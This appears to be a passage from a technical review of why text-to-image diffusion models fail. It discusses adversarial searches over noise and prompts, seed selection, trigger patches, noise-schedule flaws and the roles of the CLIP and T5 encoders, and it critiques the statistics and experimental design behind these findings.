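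The five categories are also far from typical. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ranked them by how few iterations the search needed to find a failure, and picked five common objects from those that needed the fewest. The rates therefore apply to some of the objects the models handle worst. An alp is an odd choice for this test because a mountain is itself scenery, and a classifier could confuse it with ImageNet's separate categories for valleys and volcanoes.

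The paper doesn't state which model was used for the ranking. This matters because different models struggle with different objects. The paper mentions cats and cars as fragile on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and umbrellas and basketballs on 2.1. If the ranking came from GLIDE, for example, the list would include more of the objects that GLIDE draws unusually badly, which would exaggerate GLIDE's disadvantage.

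Three models are too few to establish the clear relation Liu and colleagues see between the search results and the random failure rate, or to show that SAGE is an efficient test of a model's stability, as they propose. The correlation between region size and failure rate is 0.97, but with three points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time. The models also differ in age, training data and design, so a generally weaker model could do worse on every measure without one measure predicting another. The search also has an advantage on GLIDE, because about half of its runs should start from noise that already fails.

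The region sizes are also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues describe how they grow a region only for distorted pictures, and they don't define the normalised size. This size can't be the probability that random noise fails, because GLIDE's value is 0.060 and half of its pictures fail.

A better test would compare many categories within one model. Generating 100 random pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories would take 100,000 pictures, only a third more than Liu and colleagues generated for this experiment. If the categories where SAGE finds failures fastest also failed most often with random noise, the search would be useful for predicting which categories are least reliable.

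### Some seeds are better than others

Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024) studied ordinary seeds in *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*. They generated about 46 million pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL Turbo, using seeds 0 to 1,023 and 22,512 prompts. They scored each seed by its FID, which measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, the best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97 (lower is better). The ranking was similar on a second set of prompts, so the differences between seeds weren't just luck.

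Xu and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the 1,024 seeds had produced a picture. It was right more than 99.9% of the time for both models. This doesn't show that seeds affect quality, because every picture from one seed starts from the same noise array, and a classifier could recognise a faint trace of that array that no person would notice. A map of the areas the classifier relied on showed nothing that Xu and colleagues could interpret.

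Seeds also differ in visible ways. Some tend to produce greyscale pictures, white skies or borders, whatever the prompt. The seed largely determines a given object's position, size and depth.

The gap between the best and worst seeds overstates what a user gains by choosing well. When Xu and colleagues drew from a pool of 65 good seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0, the FID improved only to 19.05, from 19.33 with random seeds. The single best seed scored 21.60, worse than random seeds, probably because FID also rewards variety and pictures that start from the same noise share many features. Part of the gap between single seeds may therefore reflect how repetitive their pictures are.

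Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, measured failures more directly by asking Stable Diffusion 2.1 for four objects of the same kind, such as four apples, in various settings. They generated 480 pictures with each of five seeds and had CogVLM2, a vision-language model, count the objects. The seeds produced the right number of objects in 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3% of pictures. Chance would rarely produce such a spread ($p = 0.00012$), but it could explain the differences among the four lower seeds. With new kinds of object, the best seed scored 38.3% and the worst 17.5%.

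Layout seems to be the reason some seeds succeed more often than others. In a small set of prompts for two objects, seed 50 tended to place them side by side along a diagonal, with plenty of room, and 14 of 16 pictures were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into a tiny area or lost them, and only 3 of 16 were correct. A seed can therefore suit one request better than another. For example, Li and colleagues note that vertical arrangements help with "on top of".

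Newer models still depend on the seed. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (Zhang, Liu and Hong, 2026) tests a seed-selection method called ABSS on eight models. ABSS starts ten pictures per prompt, pauses them after 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and completes only the three that give the most attention to the prompt's main nouns. The table shows average ImageReward scores, which estimate human preference, on a benchmark of varied prompts.

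| Model | Random seeds | ABSS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | -0.237 | -0.197 | 0.040 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | -0.265 | -0.167 | 0.099 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 0.021 | 0.156 | 0.134 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.268 |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 0.813 | 0.814 | 0.001 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 Medium | 0.978 | 1.029 | 0.051 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.037 | 1.134 | 0.097 |
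| FLUX.1 | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.018 |

The gains average 0.135 on the four older models and 0.042 on the four newer ones. This could mean that seeds matter less in newer models. It could also mean that ABSS is worse at identifying good seeds for these models, because they process text and image together and ABSS has to measure attention differently. Comparing the best and worst of the ten seeds for each prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

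Zhang and colleagues argue from examples that bad seeds cause less obvious failures in newer models. In their examples, bad images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 are plainly wrong, while those from Hunyuan-DiT and Stable Diffusion 3.0 look convincing until someone notices a malformed object or a missing detail. The claim is plausible, but they don't report how often these subtler failures occur.

### Patches that attract objects

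One explanation for these differences is that small areas of the noise determine where objects appear. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, call such areas trigger patches. They took 20,000 noise arrays and 25 prompts, five each for a sports ball, stop sign, bear, handbag and apple. An object detector found the object in each picture, and they calculated how widely the centres $(x, y)$ of its boxes varied for each noise array:

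$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathrm{Var}(y)\big)$$

A low $H$ means the object keeps appearing in the same place. For about a tenth of the arrays, $H$ was close to zero across the five sports-ball prompts. When Ban and colleagues pasted low-$H$ patches into other arrays, objects usually appeared where the patch was pasted more often than with a patch of fresh noise (8%) or a randomly chosen patch (1%). The same patch could attract a bear or a baseball glove, so it affects where an object appears but not which object it is.

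The prompt and the noise can disagree. Ban and colleagues asked for various objects "on the right side", using one noise array of each kind:

| Trigger patches in the noise | Object on the right | On the left | On both sides | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong patch on the right | 63.5% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 23.9% |
| Strong patch on the left | 35.0% | 32.5% | 8.8% | 23.7% |
| Patches spread out | 25.0% | 10.0% | 11.3% | 53.7% |

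With the patch on the left, the object was almost as likely to follow the noise as the prompt. Three arrays are too few for exact conclusions because they differ in many ways besides their trigger patches.

Ban and colleagues found that trigger patches are statistical outliers within otherwise normal noise. SAGE's outlier tests ignore position, so they could easily miss these patches. Suppose a search adds 0.25 to every number in a patch of 24 × 24 positions across all four channels. The patch has 2,304 numbers, so without this change its average would typically be within 0.02 of zero, and a shift of 0.25 is twelve standard deviations of that average. But the average of the whole array rises by only 0.035, below SAGE's limit of 0.05, and its variance barely changes.

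Trigger patches could explain SAGE's background-only pictures. If no part of the noise attracts an object strongly, the model might fill the whole picture with scenery. In related evidence from ABSS, seeds that give the main noun little attention in the early steps tend to produce worse pictures, sometimes without the subject. But patches work for many kinds of object, so they don't explain why umbrellas or unicycles are especially prone to failure. No one seems to have tested the trigger-patch explanation by pasting a strong patch into one of SAGE's background-only arrays and checking whether the object comes back.

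### Brightness hidden in the noise

Another explanation starts from a flaw in training. Li and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found broad features such as brightness in the initial noise, including *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps Are Flawed*, by Shanchuan Lin and colleagues (2024). The noise schedule sets how much of a training picture remains at each step. Nothing should remain by the last step, but in Stable Diffusion's usual schedule the network still receives the picture at about 7% of its original strength, mixed with almost full-strength noise.

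That 7% is too small to detect in any single number, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but it is easy to detect in an average. Suppose one of the four channels averages 1 across a very bright picture. Its average in the noisy version is then about 0.07, while the noise alone would typically move the average of 4,096 numbers by only 0.016. The network can therefore learn to detect brightness and other broad patterns in what should be pure noise. At generation time, it treats similar patterns in the random array as part of the picture. Since averages over the random array are always close to zero, the model has difficulty producing very bright or very dark pictures.

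This explanation fits SAGE's distorted pictures well. A broad pattern in the noise would affect the network in the same way under any prompt, which is consistent with the failures that persist when the prompt changes. SAGE's limits also allow such patterns. If all of the permitted change in the average went into one channel, that channel could average 0.2. The network would treat this as the trace of a picture with an average of about 3 in that channel, well outside the normal range. Liu and colleagues could check this by comparing the channel averages of their failing arrays with those of random ones.

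The noise schedule can't explain every failure, because SAGE also found failing inputs for StyleGAN-XL, which doesn't have one. The most convincing test of the schedule's role would be to run the same search on a model and on a version of it retrained so that the last step of the schedule contains only noise.

### Pictures between two kinds of training data

Distorted pictures could also arise because the model blends things that never occur together in its training data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) showed this kind of blending in a diffusion model trained on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Of 100 million samples, a small share fell between the clusters, where there was no training data. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. More training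 data and more denoising steps also reduced the share of samples between clusters.

The failures have been traced to the score function, which gives the direction in which a noisy sample should move to become more probable. Halfway between two clusters, the correct direction flips suddenly. The network learns a smoother version of that change, so some samples are pushed only weakly toward either cluster and stay in the gap.

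A similar failure occurs with pictures. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on images with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, and it sometimes drew two of the same shape. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, drew hands with extra fingers. Neither model used text prompts, so the experiments don't show how often blending causes failures in models such as Stable Diffusion.

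Blending would explain why SAGE's failing noise has failing neighbours. If the sampler adds no noise of its own, a small change to the initial noise normally makes a small change to the picture. There should then be a connected strip between noise that gives one kind of picture and noise that gives another, where the pictures are something in between. But where this strip lies should depend on the prompt, since different prompts lead to different kinds of picture. SAGE's distortions persist under other prompts, which counts against blending as their main cause. Blending fits the background-only pictures even less, because a natural landscape is the kind of image the model has seen in training.

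Aithal and colleagues also offer a way to test whether blending explains SAGE's distorted pictures. During denoising, the model repeatedly estimates the finished picture, and for blended samples these estimates vary more than usual in the last few steps. On their artificial data, a threshold on this variation removed over 95% of the impossible samples and kept 96% of the good ones. If SAGE's distorted pictures showed the same variation, the blending explanation would be more credible.

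### Choosing or correcting the noise

The easiest remedy is to use seeds that have worked before. Li and colleagues tested 100 seeds on a small set of prompts and kept the best three for each number of objects and each spatial relation. With these seeds, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the right number of objects in 43.0% of pictures, up from 37.5%, and the right spatial relation in 23.4%, up from 17.8%. They used CogVLM2 to choose the seeds but GPT-4o to score the final pictures, so the gain doesn't just reflect one model's scoring errors. Reusing seeds reduces variety, because every user who asks for four objects gets the same few layouts.

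ABSS chooses seeds separately for each prompt, which avoids fixed layouts but takes about 45% more computation per finished picture. It also needs access to the model's attention, so users of closed models can't run it. Ban and colleagues instead select noise with a trigger patch in the place the prompt specifies, which raised the success rate from 57.1% to 83.6%.

To keep random seeds, developers can train the model on its own pictures from reliable ones. Li and colleagues changed only the parts of the attention layers that match picture locations to words. These are the shares of correct pictures:

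| Training of Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Number of objects | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 17.8% |
| Pictures from random seeds | 41.8% | 22.0% |
| Pictures from reliable seeds | 48.5% | 28.6% |
| Random seeds, corrected prompts | 49.2% | 32.0% |
| Reliable seeds, corrected prompts | 51.3% | 36.6% |

For the last two rows, CogVLM2 rewrote any prompt that didn't match its picture. This helped random seeds so much that the remaining advantage of reliable seeds, 2.1 points for numbers and 4.6 for relations, could be due to chance. Reliable seeds clearly help when the prompts contain errors, probably because they produce more training pictures that match their prompts.

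Developers can also train a separate network to correct the noise. Golden Noise trains a network called NPNet, which takes the random array and the prompt's text vectors and returns an adjusted array. The image generator stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues compared NPNet with random seeds on Hunyuan-DiT, using four scores on each of three benchmarks. NPNet did better in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six. Zhang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but they used the published version of NPNet.

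In *Golden RPG*, Li (2026) attributes part of the problem to the way NPNet uses the whole prompt to adjust every part of the array, so it can't adjust the left side for a red apple and the right side for a blue cup. Li combined NPNet with RPG, a method that assigns parts of a prompt to areas of the picture. Over 220 prompts, the average CLIP score rose by only 0.6%, and 38% of the pictures scored worse than with RPG alone. Any change to the noise produces a different picture, and even a useless correction would make about half of the pictures worse, so the 38% doesn't by itself show a serious defect.

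*Golden RPG* adds a part that adjusts each area of the noise to its own piece of the prompt, and another that decides how strongly to apply the change:

$$z_{\text{out}} = z_{\text{a}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{b}} - z_{\text{a}})$$

Here $z_{\text{b}}$, unlike $z_{\text{a}}$, includes an extra adjustment for each area, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 to 0.6. A small network lowers $\alpha$ when the prompt doesn't divide naturally into areas. Li reports that people preferred the results to those of the strongest competing method about 67% of the time.

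All these methods aim to improve ordinary pictures, and none of their developers tested them on noise found by adversarial search. Running SAGE's failing arrays through NPNet would show whether a learned correction can repair them. A stricter test would repeat the search with the correction in place, since SAGE might find other noise that the correction makes worse.

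## Do the failing prompts point to the text encoder, the image generator or the training data?

If the prompt "A photo of a cat tracking bears" produces an image without a cat, either the text encoder or the image generator could be at fault. The encoder may turn the prompt into vectors that don't express its meaning, or the generator may produce the wrong image from adequate vectors. The training data can cause either fault, because each network may have been trained on too few examples of some words or scenes.

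### Ten kinds of failing prompt

Liu and colleagues sorted the natural prompts that SAGE found into ten categories. The last column gives the average share of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures that people judged wrong.

| Category | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | "A photo of a cat fighting fish" gives a fish and no cat | 66.3% |
| Nouns and verbs | "A cat drawing a flower" gives a drawing of a cat and a flower | 90.4% |
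| Nouns and adjectives | An adjective changes the wrong object | 91.5% |
| Subjects and objects | A bottle of wine has a cat's head | 78.9% |
| Words with salient features | "Khasi people" takes over a prompt about a dancing cat | 73.3% |
| Composition | "Several people and a panda" gives only pandas | 80.7% |
| Numbers | The picture doesn't match the number in the prompt | 95.5% |
| Parts | "Cat feet" gives fluffy human feet | 87.3% |
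| Viewpoints | "Looking from below" gives a cat seen from the front | 89.5% |
| Fractions | Half a cat becomes a floating cat face (on DeepFloyd) | 71.8% |

These rates probably come from clear examples rather than everything SAGE found. Nine of the ten are above 67.5%, the average for all of SAGE's successful prompts on this model. Only the rate for actions is lower. If the ten categories covered all of those prompts, actions would have to make up at least 78% of them to bring the average down to 67.5%.

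Liu and colleagues made the categories by hand, "based on the underlying causes". A label such as "nouns and verbs" therefore includes a judgement about what went wrong, and a high failure rate within the category can't confirm that judgement. Many prompts would also fit more than one category. For example, a prompt about a cat chasing dogs involves an action, a subject and an object, and a composition of several animals.

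To look for causes, researchers used LLaMA to replace the important words in the failing prompts with synonyms and to reword the rest of each prompt while keeping its main idea. They also swapped subjects and objects, and compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd.

### When a verb removes the cat

"A photo of a cat and fish" usually produces a good picture. Replacing "and" with "fighting" leaves 97% of the pictures without a cat. "Tracking" has nearly the same effect in pictures of a cat and bears (96%), and "chasing" leads to failure in 66% of pictures of a cat and dogs. With "playing with" instead of "chasing", the rate falls to 29%. If each rate comes from 100 pictures, the 95% interval for the difference is about 24 to 50 percentage points, so the verb clearly affects the failure rate.

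The first of three reasons Liu and colleagues suggest is that the model attaches the verb to the wrong noun. A fighting fish is a real kind of fish, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 consistently draws one when the prompt asks for a cat fighting fish. Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd don't make this mistake. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also has a CLIP text encoder, though an older one with different training data, so using CLIP doesn't make the mistake inevitable. The prompt's ambiguity is also part of the cause. "A cat that is fighting a fish" would rule out the other reading, and testing it would show how much of the 97% failure rate is due to the compound noun.

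Some scenes are also rare in real life. Liu and colleagues mention a cat teaching a horse how to walk and a bird running back. An encoder may have been trained on few sentences like these, and a generator on few pictures of them, so this explanation mainly concerns the training data.

Their last suggestion is that the generator has trouble drawing the unusual shapes an animal's body can take when an action makes it bend or stretch. For the chasing prompt, the pictures often show an unidentifiable thing running after a dog. This looks like a failure to draw a running cat, since the model has put something in the cat's place.

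All three reasons could explain why "playing with" is easier than "chasing". Photographs of cats playing are common, a playing cat can sit or lie down, and "playing with dogs" isn't a familiar compound. A tester would have to change one factor at a time, for example by comparing two equally rare scenes, one with a running cat and one with a sitting cat. The failure rate for "a cat and dogs", with no verb, would also help, because some of the 29% may come from the difficulty of drawing two kinds of animal.

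The reasons also don't obviously explain the cat tracking bears, because "tracking bears" isn't a kind of bear and the cat is usually missing rather than misshapen. Captions that mention tracking bears probably go with pictures of bears, footprints or people in a forest, which would make this a data problem. This is a guess, but anyone with the captions could check it.

### Comparing CLIP and T5

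The main evidence against the text encoder is that DeepFloyd, whose encoder is the large language model T5-XXL, does much better on many of the failing prompts. These are the average failure rates according to people:

| Category | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (CLIP) | DeepFloyd (T5-XXL) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Nouns and verbs | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Nouns and adjectives | 91.5% | 31.4% |
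| Subjects and objects | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Words with salient features | 73.3% | 38.6% |

Liu and colleagues also report that DeepFloyd is better at composition, numbers and fractions, though it still often gets numbers and fractions wrong. They conclude that CLIP causes most failures to capture how words relate to each other, and that a better language model would reduce them. When a failure remains even with DeepFloyd's T5 text encoder, as with object parts and viewpoints, they attribute it to the image generator.

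However, the two models differ in much more than their encoders. Stable Diffusion generates a compressed representation of an image, while DeepFloyd generates a tiny image in pixels that further networks enlarge. DeepFloyd's main generator is also several times larger than Stable Diffusion's, and the two models were trained on different sets of captioned images. Any of these differences could make DeepFloyd better at following a prompt.

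The choice of prompts is an even bigger problem. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, with 40 failures in common. A search on the first model returns its 100 failures. The second model fails on only 40 of them, so it looks much better, but a search on the second model would give the opposite result. Liu and colleagues don't say which model's search supplied the prompts for their comparison. The failing prompts they print mostly come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, so the comparison probably favours DeepFloyd.

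A direct search of DeepFloyd supports this suspicion. The prompts that succeed in that search cause failures in 60.4% of pictures, compared with 67.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. In the five categories above, the simple averages are 38% for DeepFloyd and 80% for Stable Diffusion. DeepFloyd therefore seems to have many serious failures that prompts from Stable Diffusion would miss.

The differences between categories are better evidence than the overall gap. On actions, DeepFloyd fails about three-quarters as often as Stable Diffusion 2.1, while on nouns and verbs it fails less than a third as often. If DeepFloyd's advantage came only from the choice of prompts, we would expect a more even improvement across categories. The pattern fits the idea that T5 helps most when the relation between words determines the picture. The evidence would be more convincing if Liu and colleagues gave the number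 of prompts in each category, since a handful could produce large differences.

A comparison on ordinary test prompts is less favourable to T5. *Photorealism, Bias, and Beyond*, an evaluation of 26 models, reports that people rated DALL-E 2 highest on prompts about objects, counts and spatial relations, and the largest version of DeepFloyd second. DALL-E 2 is built around CLIP and DeepFloyd uses T5-XXL, so a model with CLIP can beat one with T5-XXL on this kind of prompt. Neither model did well. DALL-E 2 reached only 47.2% accuracy on one of the tests that used an object detector.

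DeepFloyd also fails differently on actions. Models with CLIP tend to produce an attractive picture without the key object, while DeepFloyd produces pictures in which all the key objects appear but look strange or distorted 33.2% of the time. If that is a share of all its pictures for action prompts, it accounts for about two-thirds of the failures. Liu and colleagues infer that T5 understands some of the actions and the generator can't draw them. It is plausible that the generator can't draw them, but the pictures are weak evidence that T5 understands them. An encoder that recognised only "cat" and "dog" and ignored the verb could also lead to a picture with both animals.

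Liu and colleagues' explanation of the failures with parts and viewpoints has the same problem. When asked for cat feet, the models produce something furry with toes, so they have picked up part of the request. Sometimes they draw a fluffy part floating by itself. Adding a description such as "looking from below" can even produce more pictures of a symmetrical face looking straight ahead. Liu and colleagues blame the generator because both models fail. But both models also learned from captioned pictures on the web, where most animals probably face the camera and few captions mention the viewpoint. The two models have different encoders and different generators, so a weakness they share could just as well come from the data.

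### How CLIP learns to neglect word order

CLIP's training gives a reason to expect trouble with relations. During training, CLIP receives a large batch of pictures with their captions and has to match them. For a picture with vector $I$ and a caption with vector $T$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(I,T)/\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(I,T_j)/\theta)}$$

where the sum covers every caption in the batch and $\theta$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when the picture is much closer to its own caption than to the others.

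A text encoder trained to match pictures with captions might be given a picture of a man teaching a woman. If the other captions in the batch describe dogs, kitchens and cars, the words "man", "woman" and "teaching" are enough to find the right one, so the encoder gains almost nothing by representing who is teaching whom. That would help if the batch also contained "a woman teaching a man", but this rarely happens by chance. T5, by contrast, learned to fill in missing pieces of text, a task in which word order often matters.

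This explains why CLIP can behave like a bag of words, and why MULTIMON found that CLIP often gives nearly the same vector to sentences with reversed roles. But those results mostly concern CLIP's summary of the whole text. Stable Diffusion receives separate token vectors, which may preserve information about word order that the summary loses. It is therefore reasonable to suspect the encoder, but these results don't prove that the generator never received the right information.

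Liu and colleagues add that many of CLIP's training pictures show a single object, which could train it to combine all the features in a caption into one object. They use this to explain the cat-headed wine bottle and a corgi with a beak. DeepFloyd still fails in 42.6% of pictures in this category, so CLIP's training can't fully explain merged objects.

### What reading from left to right can explain

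CLIP's text encoder reads only from left to right, whereas each vector from T5's encoder can draw on the whole prompt. CLIP's vector for "cat" is therefore the same in "A photo of a cat tracking bears" as in "A photo of a cat", so damage to that vector can't explain why the cat disappears from the picture. Stable Diffusion's generator receives 77 vectors. The first six, for the start marker and "A photo of a cat", stay the same when someone adds "tracking bears", but the other 71 can change. All 71 can carry information about the cat in the plain prompt. In the longer one they may carry more about bears, and the generator may give them most of its attention. The encoder and the generator could therefore both contribute to this failure.

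The direction of reading could also explain the cat drawing a flower. CLIP's encoder computes the vector for "drawing" using only the text up to that word, "A photo of a cat drawing", which sounds like a photo of a picture of a cat. The words that show "drawing" is a verb come later and can't change its vector. As expected under this explanation, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produces a drawing of a cat and a flower. T5's vector for "drawing" can also depend on "a flower", and DeepFloyd has its largest advantage on failures of this type. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation, but a simple test would be the prompt "A photo of a cat that is drawing a flower", where "is" comes before "drawing" and marks it as a verb. If the failure rate fell far below 95%, CLIP's reading order would be a likely cause.

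Adjectives allow a similar test. In the prompt "a red cube and a blue ball", the text encoder's vector for "ball" can include information from "red", but its vector for "cube" can't include information from "blue". If the colors get mixed up mainly in the text encoder, red balls should appear more often than blue cubes. If the generator mixes them up, we wouldn't expect this difference.

### The first object or the last word?

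Liu and colleagues report that CLIP is biased towards the last word of a prompt, especially if it is a noun, and that a word with salient features does more harm at the end of the prompt. They see the same bias in the universal token embeddings they append to prompts.

However, SAGE's design makes such a bias easy to find. The search adds words only after the key object and tries to make that object disappear, so its successes are mostly cases in which later words override an earlier one. It can't find a prompt whose first object makes the last one disappear. Even if both kinds of failure were equally common, the results would suggest a bias towards the end of the prompt.

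CLIP's text encoder could favour either the first or the last object in a prompt. Each word can influence the vectors of the words after it but not those before it, which should favour the first object. But the padding vectors come right after the last word and make up most of what the generator receives for a short prompt. If they mainly represent recent words, the last object will have an advantage.

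A fair test would use pairs of objects in both orders, such as "a cat and a bear" and "a bear and a cat", and count how often each object is missing. This would separate the effect of position from the effect of the object, since a model may draw bears more reliably than cats. If the cat were missing from 30% of pictures when it came first and 10% when it came second, and the bear showed the same pattern, the model would be more likely to omit the object named first.

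### ATM's four patterns

In *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, Du and colleagues describe four patterns in the prompts that ATM found on Stable Diffusion. Their tests are small, but some come closer to identifying a mechanism than comparing two whole models does.

**Generation speed.** One of ATM's edits replaced "peak" with "peafowl" in a long description of a mountain. The model drew the bird but not the mountain. To test whether the surrounding words caused this, Du and colleagues wrote separate short prompts about a mountain and a peafowl, ran each through the text encoder separately and joined the results. The picture still showed almost nothing of the mountain.

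This is some of the best evidence for a fault in the generator. The encoder processed the two nouns separately, so it couldn't have mixed them up or let one weaken the other. The generator received a complete description of each but drew only one. The encoder may still have given "peafowl" a vector that attracts more attention, but the two nouns competed only in the generator.

Du and colleagues think that the bird wins because its shape forms sooner. They measure speed with SSIM, a score for how similar two pictures are in structure. If $\tilde x_t$ is the picture with $t$ steps left and $\tilde x_0$ is the finished one, then

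$$s(t) = \mathrm{SSIM}(\tilde x_t, \tilde x_0), \qquad v(t) \approx s(t) - s(t+1)$$

For instance, if the score rises from 0.40 to 0.46 in one step, the speed at that step is 0.06. Among 1,000 pictures of various classes generated from the same initial noise, some took shape much sooner than others. The pattern looked the same with LPIPS, a second measure of similarity.

Objects form at different speeds, but this doesn't show that the faster one wins. The background also affects the measurement, since a bird on a plain lawn may reach its final structure sooner than one among leaves. Du and colleagues could measure each object's speed when generated alone, use it to predict the winner in several hundred pairs, and compare their accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

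**Similar outlines.** The prompt "A photo of a silver salmon and a feather" produces a salmon-shaped feather. To find out why, Du and colleagues started generating a salmon, then switched the prompt to "a photo of a feather" with about 42 of the 50 steps left. The model turned the rough salmon into a feather with a similar outline, much like the picture from the combined prompt. When they switched to "a photo of a magician", no magician appeared.

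Here too, the encoder handled only one object at a time, so the blend came from the generator. The picture had a rough layout after a few steps, and the model filled it with whatever the new prompt described if the shape was suitable. This offers a second explanation for SAGE's merged objects. The cat-headed bottle may have come from a rough shape that suited both a sitting cat and a bottle, rather than from CLIP's tendency to combine features.

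Du and colleagues show more pairs that behave this way, but they chose the pairs after seeing them blend. They define the pattern with a threshold for how similar two outlines must be but don't give its value, so nobody can use the pattern to predict which new pairs will blend.

**Double meanings.** When ATM adds a ball to a prompt for a bat, the model draws sports equipment instead of the animal. The attention map for "bat" covers the wooden bat in the picture, so the model did draw something for that word. Du and colleagues also generated 100 pictures each for the original prompt, the prompt with the ball and a prompt that names a baseball bat, and compared their CLIP vectors. The pictures of animals were closer to the text of the original prompt than the pictures of baseball bats were. Pictures for the prompt with the ball were spread across both groups.

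The example is more useful for showing where the model determines a word's meaning. "Ball" comes after "bat", so it can't change CLIP's vector for "bat". The generator receives the same vector for that word in both prompts, yet it draws an animal for one and a piece of wood for the other. It must be using the later vectors to interpret the earlier one. Some of what we would call understanding the sentence therefore happens in the generator, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to one network or the other.

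The prompt "A photo of a warthog and a traitor" produces something like a military vehicle or aircraft. The American A-10 attack plane is nicknamed the Warthog, so the model may have used that meaning. This image is much harder to justify than the wooden bat, because "traitor" gives a reader little reason to think of a plane.

The last pattern concerns word order and comes from a long description of clogs as a type of footwear, often made of wood and associated with Dutch culture. When "pistol" replaced "footwear", before the word "clogs", the model drew a pistol. When it replaced "Dutch", after "clogs", the model still drew clogs. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to position, but the two replacements also change the meaning in different ways. The first describes clogs as "a type of pistol", while the second only adds a meaningless phrase, "pistol and Scandinavian cultures", at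 the end.

They also tried "A photo of A, B and C" with a cat, a pistol and clogs in all six orders, which is a cleaner test because the meaning stays the same. The pictures changed with the order, but they don't report how often each object appeared, and a few pictures can't show whether one position is better than another. In their formal statement of the pattern, a word before the noun takes over for some nouns and a word after it for others, so it doesn't support a general bias towards the last word.

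Du and colleagues also cite two studies of the generator's inner workings. The DAAM study, which introduced the method behind the attention maps, found that naming two things of the same kind can make the picture worse, and that an adjective's attention can spread too widely over the picture. Attend-and-Excite found that Stable Diffusion can leave out a subject completely. Its method corrects this by adjusting the half-finished picture until each subject gets enough attention. When this brings back a missing object, the text vectors must have contained enough information to draw it.

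### Failure rates and fixed text vectors

Comparing pictures generated from the same prompt is simpler and needs no access to attention maps. The pictures all use the same text vectors, so the difference between a good one and a bad one must come from the noise and what the generator does with it. *TIAM* (2024) introduces a metric based on a prompt's success rate over different initial noise.

About 71% of the pictures generated for the prompt about a cat playing with dogs are correct. The prompt's text vectors are therefore good enough to produce a correct picture, and a more reliable generator might produce one every time. When the prompt describes a cat tracking bears, only 4% of the pictures include a cat. Such a low rate makes the text encoder a more likely cause, though the mountain and peafowl example shows that a generator can also leave out an object that the text vectors describe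 well.

The encoder could still be at fault when a prompt fails only some of the time. If the vectors for "a cat drawing a flower" were equally compatible with a cat that draws and a drawing of a cat, the random noise would determine which one appeared, and half of the pictures would be right by chance.

### A million captions

Chen and colleagues used FailureAtlas, the search that combined objects with attributes, to check whether the failures were related to the training data. They randomly sampled one million items from LAION-2B-en, the collection of English captions and pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and counted how often each object and attribute in their vocabulary appeared in the captions. On average, the ones that the model drew badly appeared less often.

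They also tried to determine which individual failures come from a lack of data. For an error slice $s$, they attribute the failure to scarcity if

$$f(s) < \alpha \bar f$$

where $f(s)$ is the share of training items that contain the slice, $\bar f$ is the average share for slices in the same layer of the search tree, and $\alpha$ sets how strict the rule is. Among objects with no attributes, a substantial part of the failures fell below the threshold.

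The average is a misleading standard because a few words are far more common than the rest. Suppose one object occurs 910 times and nine others occur 10 times each. The average is 100, so nine of the ten objects count as scarce at $\alpha = 1$, whether or not the model can draw them. The share of failures below the threshold means little unless we also know the share for objects the model draws well. The comparison of averages is more useful, and it points towards scarcity.

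The sample is large enough to compare common objects, but too small to reliably distinguish a rare combination, such as a sitting zebra, from one that is absent from LAION-2B-en. The full dataset has more than two billion items, so a sample of one million contains less than one in 2,000 of them. A combination that occurs once in the sample could have over 2,000 pictures in the full dataset, and one that never occurs could still have hundreds.

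A correlation with frequency could also have other causes. Rare objects may be harder to draw because they are intricate or vary a lot in appearance. The vision-language model that judges the pictures also learned from captioned images, so it may be worse at recognising rare objects. It agreed with people on 96% of objects overall, so its errors are unlikely to explain all 162 failing objects, but if they were mostly on rare objects, they would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

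Some common objects fail too, including "badminton" and "sensor". Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause could be poor data quality, the difficulty of the objects themselves, the training procedure or the model's design, but they don't settle on one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often distorts or omits the racket or the shuttlecock in images of badminton, and these thin or small objects may be hard to draw in a compressed picture. "Sensor" could fail because the word covers many devices that look nothing alike, so even thousands of captions may not teach the model one recognisable appearance. Chen and colleagues say that more data would not necessarily fix a failure, even one they attribute to scarce data.

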